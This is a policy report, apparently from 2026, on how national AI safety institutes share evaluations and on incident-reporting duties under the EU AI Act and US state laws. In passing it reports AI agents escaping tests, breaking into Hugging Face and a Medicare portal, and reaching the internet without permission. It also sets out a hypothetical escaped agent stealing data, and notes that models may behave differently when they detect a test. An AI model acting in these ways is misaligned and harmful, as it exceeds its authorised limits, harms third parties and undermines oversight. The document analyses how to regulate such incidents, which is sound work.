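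This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody has run the two systems side by side. ENISA's wait is weak evidence about compulsory access, since ENISA is a cybersecurity agency and not the body that enforces the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's most generous promises also followed an export order, which suggests that a government can get deep access through pressure too.

The main objection is that the developer chooses what the testers see. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute dependent on volunteered models "has no teeth", and argued for mandatory independent testing. A developer could withhold a model because it expects the model to do badly. There is no sign that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 for this reason, since American organisations received it, but UK AISI could not check for itself.

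The two positions can be combined. A law could require developers to submit every model above a certain capability for testing before release, while leaving deeper cooperation voluntary. Developers could then no longer choose which of these models to submit, but testers would still have help from the developers' engineers. Anthropic has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

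Such a law would work best in the developer's home country. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain, so the condition would not have applied. And if the US government forbade the transfer, as it did in June, a developer could not obey both countries.

A paper announced by the University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. For Britain, this would address the obstacle it faced in June, and probably the one in September. The guarantee would still have to withstand sudden changes in US policy. The US government lifted its June order after 18 days and abandoned its September request within weeks of the first reports about it.

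## Sharing evaluation work among national AI institutes

The University of Surrey paper recommends that governments guarantee one another access, which would go well beyond what national AI institutes have promised one another so far. The institutes' agreements mostly concern how to test a model. An institute still depends on the developer and its home government for access to the model and for permission to tell others about the results.

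### The UK–US memorandum

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, and on 1 April 2024 they agreed on a memorandum for working together. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* also promised exchanges of expert staff, but the UK document says only that the institutes would explore them.

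A public model was easy to start with because neither institute needed a developer's permission to discuss it. Results for unreleased models are harder to share. The institutes meant to exchange information about all their work, but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". One institute's contract with a developer can therefore limit what it shares with the other.

The two institutes could do more together when a developer gave both of them access. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release, and published their findings.

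The memorandum describes what the two sides intend to do and is subordinate to national law, so it gave Britain little protection in June 2026, when the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

### The network and its change of name

In November 2024 a larger group formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

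The two leading members soon changed their institutes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* interprets as a sharper focus on national security. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its institute into CAISI, whose tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American companies. Both governments still wanted to know whether models could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, but now treated this mainly as a question of security and, for the United States, competition.

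The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) noted the word dropped from the name. Britain became the network's coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Narayan, the AI minister, justified the work as a way to build trust in AI, which the government wanted more people to adopt.

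All ten members stayed in the network after it changed its name. The new name's emphasis on measurement probably made it easier for the Trump administration to remain, since measurement is useful to a government whether it wants to restrict AI or sell more of it. In February 2026 NIST announced the network's first list of agreed testing practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

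The members met again in Seoul in July, alongside a major machine-learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents and completed the network's first full guidance document. Singapore's institute also published its own advice on testing a whole AI system, including the software around the model. France's institute suggested that evaluators short of money begin with quick tests and specify in advance which results would change a decision.

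The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It does not cover agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, or how to interpret results. Members planned to turn to agents next, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month. The network's agreed methods did not yet cover agents, which were behind most of the year's incidents.

### The joint tests

The network had run three joint tests by July 2025. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and its tendency to add false claims when answering from a supplied text. Small differences in the institutes' methods and in how they had optimised the model to run affected the scores.

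In early 2025, Singapore led a larger exercise that tested whether the safeguards of two downloadable models worked equally well in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated harmful requests into each language, then had people and an AI model judge the answers. The safeguards' strength varied with the language and the type of harm. The human and automated judges sometimes disagreed, so a low score in one language could result from poor judging as well as weak safeguards. Literal translation was also a problem because a request that sounds natural in one country may sound odd in another.

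The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led that on hacking. The institutes cared more about finding problems with the tests than about ranking the models. The named participants in the two 2025 exercises include every network member except the United States, which suggests that its involvement had narrowed though it remained a member.

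These exercises let each institute check whether institutes abroad would get the same results from the same model, which it would need to know before relying on their work. None of the exercises required members to share results for a secret model.

### Why a score may not transfer

The British and Japanese institutes could give the same model the same questions and report different scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists many possible reasons. One institute may have written clearer prompts or let the model reason longer. They may have bought access from different providers, some of which run compressed versions of models that perform worse than the originals. One may have switched off the safeguards, so that the model answered questions it would otherwise have refused.

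Under the guidance, institutes that want to compare models should always mark answers in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts depends on the purpose of the test. Identical prompts are suitable for comparing how models respond to a particular instruction. An institute that wants to know the most a model can do should instead find the prompts that work best for that model.

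Adjusting prompts can also inflate a score. If an institute adjusts its prompts until the model does well on a set of questions, then reports the result on those same questions, the prompts may not work as well on others. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the questions to adjust the prompts and holding back the rest for the final test.

The scoring rule can make an even larger difference. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. The table shows how often an institute would record the model as able to complete the attack under three rules, assuming a true success rate of 30% and independent attempts.

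| Rule | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets one attempt | 0.3 | 30% |
| At least one of five attempts must succeed | 1 − 0.7⁵ | 83% |
| At least three of five attempts must succeed | Sum of the chances of 3, 4 and 5 successes | 16% |

The 83% figure is more relevant to a defender whose attacker can keep trying, while the 16% figure is more useful for judging whether someone could rely on the model. A foreign official who saw only one figure could easily misjudge the model.

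The success rate is uncertain after only ten attempts, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60%. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI safety institute, part of the federal department ISED, gives a similar warning about larger tests. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87 may not show that it is better.

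Results from tests of agents can also differ between institutes because they depend on the tools an agent can use, the software that directs it and the computing budget. UK AISI has found that larger budgets raise success rates on hacking tasks. An agent with internet access might find the answers online. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so an institute with a more realistic test environment could get a different result from the same model.

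To use another institute's score, an institute needs the model version, the settings, the scoring rule and preferably the full logs. The network's guidance cites a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI on analysing such logs, so their cooperation on methods continued after both institutes changed their names.

### What the members exchange

The network's visible exchanges are guidance, workshops, joint tests and software. UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, for example, let other evaluators run tests and record the results in a consistent format. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says that Australia's institute contributed to the July guidance by drawing on members' experience. Countries with small institutes gain most from this work because they can adopt methods that would take them years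 to develop.

The Canadian institute proposes different levels of disclosure for different readers. The public should learn a test's purpose, method and limits. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. Trusted bodies, including the network's members, could receive sensitive material, such as successful jailbreak methods, through a secure channel. This recommendation does not show how often institutes already send one another such material.

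Institutes need the same evaluation questions to compare their results, but each additional copy, even one held by another member of the network, makes it more likely that the questions will leak into a developer's training data. The Canadian institute therefore wants evaluators to keep a large proportion of their questions private, and it considers the network's members well suited to hold them.

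Confidentiality can limit which results institutes share. If UK AISI found a dangerous weakness in an unreleased American model, it could tell the developer and use the lesson to improve its general methods, but its agreement with the developer might forbid it from sending the logs to Japan's institute. If it broke the agreement, it could lose access to the developer's next model. CAISI also does some testing in classified settings, where the developer's consent would not be enough to let a foreign institute see the results.

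Institutes can sometimes publish unfavourable results, as UK AISI did in its report on GPT-6 Astra. But that report appeared after the model's release, when the information was less commercially sensitive. Members that had not tested the model learned the results at the same time as the public.

CAISI, the network's American member, might also have fewer results to share in future. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for giving the US government up to 30 days' access to models before release. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, with NIST to be consulted. It was unclear whether the scheme would feed into CAISI's evaluations or run separately. If the security agencies kept the most important results, CAISI might not have them to share.

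The network's published work also concerns tests rather than incidents. Australia is a member, but its institute did not hear about the Medicare breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. A network built for comparing methods could help institutes understand a warning, but only after someone sends it to them.

### China outside the network

China is developing its own institutions. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Its purposes include promoting safe and fair AI development. Earlier that month, at a United Nations summit in Geneva, a Chinese government research academy, CAICT, launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools and test sets, according to Tanner and colleagues. This overlaps with the measurement network's work. If the two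 groups settle on different methods, Chinese and American officials may learn little from each other's safety scores.

CAISI has tested Chinese models without their developers' cooperation. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, which it found less capable than leading American ones and easier to hijack or jailbreak. Anyone can download the models, so CAISI needed no permission, and no contract with DeepSeek restricted what it could publish.

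Testing this way has drawbacks. CAISI could not learn from DeepSeek's staff what had gone wrong in training or which incidents the company had seen. An evaluator that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can also set it up badly and underestimate it. The network's guidance warns of this and recommends checking for large differences from the developer's own scores. Another reason for caution is that CAISI belongs to a department that wants American AI to win customers from Chinese AI, but others can download the same models and try to repeat the tests.

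Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with the strongest American models, because the developers of those models keep the weights private. They can test only what an American company chooses to sell or show them. The United States can therefore learn more by testing Chinese models than China can by testing American ones, which makes a formal exchange of results less valuable to Washington than to Beijing.

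Specialists from both sides met in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026 for a scientific exchange. It led to a joint list of research priorities, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of CAICT, Alibaba, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. Nobody from CAISI is listed as a contributor.

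The participants agreed that evaluators need tests that still work when a model detects them, and better ways to assess downloadable models that someone might retrain for harm. They also want shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. They argue for cooperation on the grounds that safety research often benefits every side and sacrifices little competitive advantage, at least where it does not expose sensitive intellectual property.

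That argument is persuasive for general methods but less so for tests of hacking ability, whose details could help attackers. The contributors took part as individuals, so their agreement does not commit any government or company. In practice, it may be useful because it gets Chinese and Western specialists used to describing the same risks in the same terms, which would help if their governments later had to discuss an incident.

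### How common cross-border notification is

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, gives a rough measure of how many countries have gone beyond such meetings. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the study, which examined public evidence from 24 countries, including China, the United States and Britain, up to the end of August.

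Researchers found "relatively stable arrangements" for taking part in international bodies and standards in 14 countries. Only seven had such arrangements for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises, and only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses.

To count among the seven, a country must have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. It must also have either an information-sharing arrangement that covers AI or a safety notice or guidance document issued jointly with a foreign institution. The count can therefore include countries with no agreement to share information and exclude countries that have a working agreement but have never joined an exercise.

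None of the criteria measures whether one government has actually warned another about an AI incident. The researchers acknowledge that a lack of public evidence does not prove that an arrangement is missing, and a secret channel would not count. The US–China agreement came after their cut-off date, and it would not have been enough to qualify either country under their rules because it includes no joint exercise.

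## Mandatory incident reports to the European Union

The European Union requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents, wherever the companies are based. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI.

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a company from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there. This gives regulators a contact for their questions, and a company that ignores the regulators risks losing its European customers.

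### The duty in the AI Act

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The text of *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the developer to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The report must include possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, the developer must also inform national authorities. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have longer to comply for models already on the market by then.

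A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

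The Act's requirement of actual harm has a partial exception for fundamental rights, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026). They think developers will struggle to apply the exception, because a company would have to work out which EU obligations protect fundamental rights, then recognise from its own data that its model had led to a breach of one.

Article 73 separately requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, which include certain tools for recruitment and medical care, to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). Their deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the incident (Loring, 2025).

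Article 73 does not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Once these duties apply, a single accident could require two reports. If hospital software built on a frontier model injured a patient, the software company might have to report to a national authority, and the model's developer might have to report to the AI Office.

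### Deadlines and contents

Article 55 does not set a deadline in days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the deadlines. Signing the Code is voluntary and helps a developer show that it complies with the Act.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
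| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. The Code allows exceptions in "exceptional circumstances" but does not define that term.

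The first report must give the dates of the incident, describe the harm, the victims and the chain of events, and identify the model involved, with the available evidence of its role. The developer must also describe its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. It can omit details it does not yet know if it says which ones are missing.

Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to reduce the risk. The developer must then send a final report within 60 days. This report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns, such as near misses.

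A near miss alone does not require an incident report, so OpenAI's discovery in May that its agents were reaching the internet without permission probably would not have triggered one.

The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches also has an uncertain legal basis. Cybersecurity breaches are not among the four harms in the Act, and the Code states that the Act's definitions prevail over its own. An intrusion that damaged nothing and exposed no personal data might therefore fall outside the reporting duty.

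Deadlines that start when developers learn of an incident can give them a reason not to look for incidents. The Code partly addresses this by instructing signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Most of the other methods it suggests are for monitoring models already on the market, but many of the 2026 break-ins began in tests.

### Reports on evaluations

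Signatories must also send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim version first.

The report must include every evaluation result relevant to the model's systemic risks. The developer explains the test tasks, the scoring, and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and compares the scores with human performance where possible. For each relevant evaluation, it supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. Officials can use these samples to check whether a low score comes from a weak model or a badly run test. The national institutes' joint tests also exposed this problem.

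The developer must justify in the report its decision that the risks are acceptable. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators and outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, it normally has to update the report at least every six months. A serious incident or near miss can require an earlier update if it materially undermines the case that the model is safe.

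This gives the AI Office more detail than most published evaluations contain, but a developer does not have to submit a Model Report for a model it keeps out of the European market. The Code also permits redactions required by national security laws that apply to the developer. The US government, which barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, could use such laws to keep parts of a report from the AI Office.

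### Negotiating and signing the Code

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting of the safety chapter. They say in their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they began nine months before the final version, which the EU published on 10 July 2025.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) dropped key performance indicators, which measure how well a company keeps its commitments, and instead made the reporting commitments more precise. The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final chapter. Companies and other interested groups commented on the drafts, but these changes do not show who asked for what.

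Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident deadlines. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

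Meta still has to obey Article 55 if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. It has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, but it has not promised to report a cybersecurity breach within five days.

The Trump administration has criticised the EU's digital rules more broadly. After the European Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission has reason to expect a similar reaction if it fines an American developer under the AI Act, although the Google dispute was not about AI incidents.

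### Who may see a report

A report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 puts all information in the report, including trade secrets, under the confidentiality rules in Article 78. The Code adds that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares this with European data-protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

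Article 78 lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, provided that the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. If an American developer reported an incident that also affected Australia, the Commission could send the details to an Australian regulator only if such an arrangement existed. It is less clear whether a testing institute such as UK AISI would qualify, since it is not a regulator.

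Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires the developer to warn the victim. Unless another law requires a warning, an affected company might have to wait until the AI Office, a national authority or the developer decides to tell it.

### The Commission's powers and first requests

The Commission could not punish anyone for breaking the reporting duty in the first year after it took effect. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate developers, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also interview company staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

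OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission of their July incidents before announcing them publicly, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI must therefore have told the Commission within about a day of recognising its agents in the Hugging Face attack, far sooner than it warned Australia about the Medicare breach. The legal duty may have sped up this report, but OpenAI was about to make the Hugging Face case public anyway, and nobody has published what it told the Commission.

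The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office.

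Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other, on copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The often-repeated figure of more than 30 companies may therefore be a poor measure of how many had to answer questions on safety.

The Commission did not publicly name the recipients. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose voluntary disclosures the AI Office had found insufficient. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 reported that Chinese companies also received requests.

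A request is a preliminary step and does not mean that a company has broken the law. It must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It is building secure test environments for this purpose, though it would still need access to the model. An EU official admitted that another US export order could delay European testing again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

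In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the rules had already made developers hand over information, but he declined to give details. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a breach, a fine or an evaluation arising from the requests. Three months is a short time for such a case, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence of whether enforcement will work.

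Staffing may be a bigger problem. The AI Office has about 125 employees for all its work. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks this is nowhere near enough.

OpenAI's reports also show how unclear the reporting threshold is. The company reported its agents' use of a German wiki, although the agents caused no measurable harm. But it filed no formal report about their use of RubyGems, a software platform where they had exchanged messages before the Hugging Face attack. The Commission confirmed the lack of a formal report to Euractiv, whose article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. The Commission nevertheless knew about the RubyGems case and was in contact with OpenAI.

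### A break-in during a test

Suppose an American developer that has signed the Code is testing a model's hacking ability. On 1 March its agent escapes, breaks into a logistics company in Lyon and copies a database of customer addresses. On 10 March the developer discovers that its agent was responsible.

If the model is already on sale in Europe, the developer probably has to report. Copying the addresses may infringe data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and the break-in would then count as a serious incident under the Act. If it is also a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due by 15 March. A developer that treated it only as a rights infringement would claim to have until 25 March. If the agent had also irreversibly disrupted a power grid, the deadline would be 12 March.

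If the developer files on 15 March and has not resolved the incident, it must submit an update by 12 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

It is uncertain whether a developer has to report an incident involving a model it has not yet released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Küsters adds in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, and concludes that there is no clear reporting channel for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament also say that the current rules do not cover the testing phase.

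The Commission disagrees. Regnier said it could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market, including through a cyberattack. The break-in in Lyon would fit that description. Article 55 partly supports this reading because it requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that an agent loose on the internet is no longer in a laboratory. A court might not accept that argument, because the developer never intended to test the agent there.

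Signatories to the Code promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. But the Code exists to help developers comply with the Act and cannot extend the Act to models it excludes.

The law is easier to apply to a test that involves both released and unreleased models. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, and the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, argues that OpenAI therefore had reporting duties. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also considers the attack reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting the attack if it had involved only an unreleased model.

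Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, perhaps through the Code or official guidance, how developers should report incidents that occur in tests before release. This clarification would help if the Act already covers such incidents. If it does not, European legislators would have to change the law to make reporting them compulsory.

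## Reporting duties inside the United States and China

A government can warn another country about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident. For this reason, Paul Triolo argues, according to VOA, that the United States and China must have domestic reporting duties before they agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Only a few U.S. states impose such duties, and China designed its rules mainly for illegal content and attacks on computer networks.

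### Whether a government could do without a legal duty

Companies already tell governments about some incidents without being legally required to. Anthropic told the US government about the visa applications its model had filed, and Hugging Face told law enforcement about the break-in within days of detecting it. A government can also use its power over a company to get this information. On the day an export order against its models ended, Anthropic promised to warn the US government promptly about serious jailbreaks.

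These routes fail when the only company that knows about an incident doesn't report it. Services Australia had not noticed the breach of its Medicare portal, and OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach to report it. If OpenAI told the US government no sooner than it told Australia, American officials could not have warned Australia any earlier. Voluntary reporting also puts the more open companies at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena point out that these companies face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

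If the US warned China about several incidents but missed one that a company had concealed, Chinese officials could not tell whether the US government had hidden it or never known about it. A legal duty for companies to report incidents would make such gaps rarer, but it would not remove the doubt, since companies can break the law. The two governments could begin without such a duty by discussing incidents that are already public, but they would need one once they promised to warn each other about every incident of a certain kind.

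The domestic duty also has to cover the incidents that the governments promise to report to each other. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. American state laws would miss most incidents of the kind Triolo described and could miss some of the kind Chan described.

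### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have adopted frontier AI laws based on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains New York's law as amended. The details for Illinois come from summaries by the Illinois Senate Democrats, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 and the technology supplier Carahsoft.

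| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same | Frontier developers, though the summaries disagree on whether this includes smaller ones |
| What counts | A "critical safety incident" | Same definition | Same definition |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after learning of the incident |
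| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Normal recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Confidentiality | Reports exempt from public records law | Same | Certain information exempt |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |
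| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Only California's law was in force during the incidents of 2026, and it defines reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A third category covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The fourth category, deception of the developer, is the only one that does not require harm.

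The 24-hour rule also applies only to an event that already meets the definition of a critical safety incident. If an agent shuts down a hospital's computers and puts patients in danger, but nobody has yet come to harm, a developer could argue that the event does not qualify and that neither deadline has started. If a patient is then injured, the 24-hour rule would probably apply, as long as other patients are still in danger.

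New York's deadline is harder to postpone than California's because the reporting period can start before the developer reaches a formal conclusion. If the Medicare breach had qualified as reportable and OpenAI had known enough by 12 August, a report would have been due in New York by 15 August, 12 days before the Californian deadline.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies have to report, because developers often keep secret how much computing power they use in training. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) counted only two publicly known frontier developers under the Californian law on 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. The number has probably grown since. The fines in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to qualify. Smaller frontier developers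 also have to report, but they face no fine under these provisions if they fail to do so.

In both states, a report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Neither state requires the report to identify the victim or the countries affected, so an official could receive a complete report and still not know which foreign government to warn.

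Normally every three months, large developers must also send California and New York a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries could reveal a developing problem before anyone gets hurt, though probably too late for an urgent warning. Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to Carahsoft.

New York's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator may be able to ask for more useful reports, but it could not easily lower a threshold set by statute.

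### From a state office to the federal government

The federal government is responsible for notifying foreign governments, but developers send their ordinary reports to the states. California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may forward incident reports to the federal government, but must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security when they do. New York's office may send incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to "other governmental entities". California's equivalent provision does not mention the risk assessments.

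Both states let officials decide whether to forward reports and set no deadline for doing so. A developer in California could file on the fifteenth day, and the report could stay in the state office indefinitely. Arnold and Llerena criticise restrictions on sharing internal risk assessments in particular, because the federal government is better equipped than a state to deal with national security threats.

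A developer's employee could reach federal officials sooner. California protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to a federal authority, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who knew only that an agent had entered a foreign statistics portal would probably not be protected.

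The most promising provision for foreign notification lets developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's. California can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. A developer that declares that it intends to use the federal standard then complies with state law by meeting it, even if it sends no report to California. New York has a similar rule but requires the developer to send the state a copy of the report at the same time. According to BillTrack50's summary, Illinois also allows developers to use certain federal rules.

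The substitute might not need an act of Congress, because guidance documents qualify. California could designate the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA if it decided that the guidance was at least as strict as its own law, including on deadlines. A developer that chose to report under the guidance and then failed to follow it would violate state law, so an otherwise voluntary federal request would become enforceable. The federal government would receive those reports directly.

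### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has put more effort into limiting state AI laws than into creating a federal reporting duty. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject the most sweeping proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied certain broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

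The administration also intervened against state bills before they became law. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary election and plans to reintroduce the bill.

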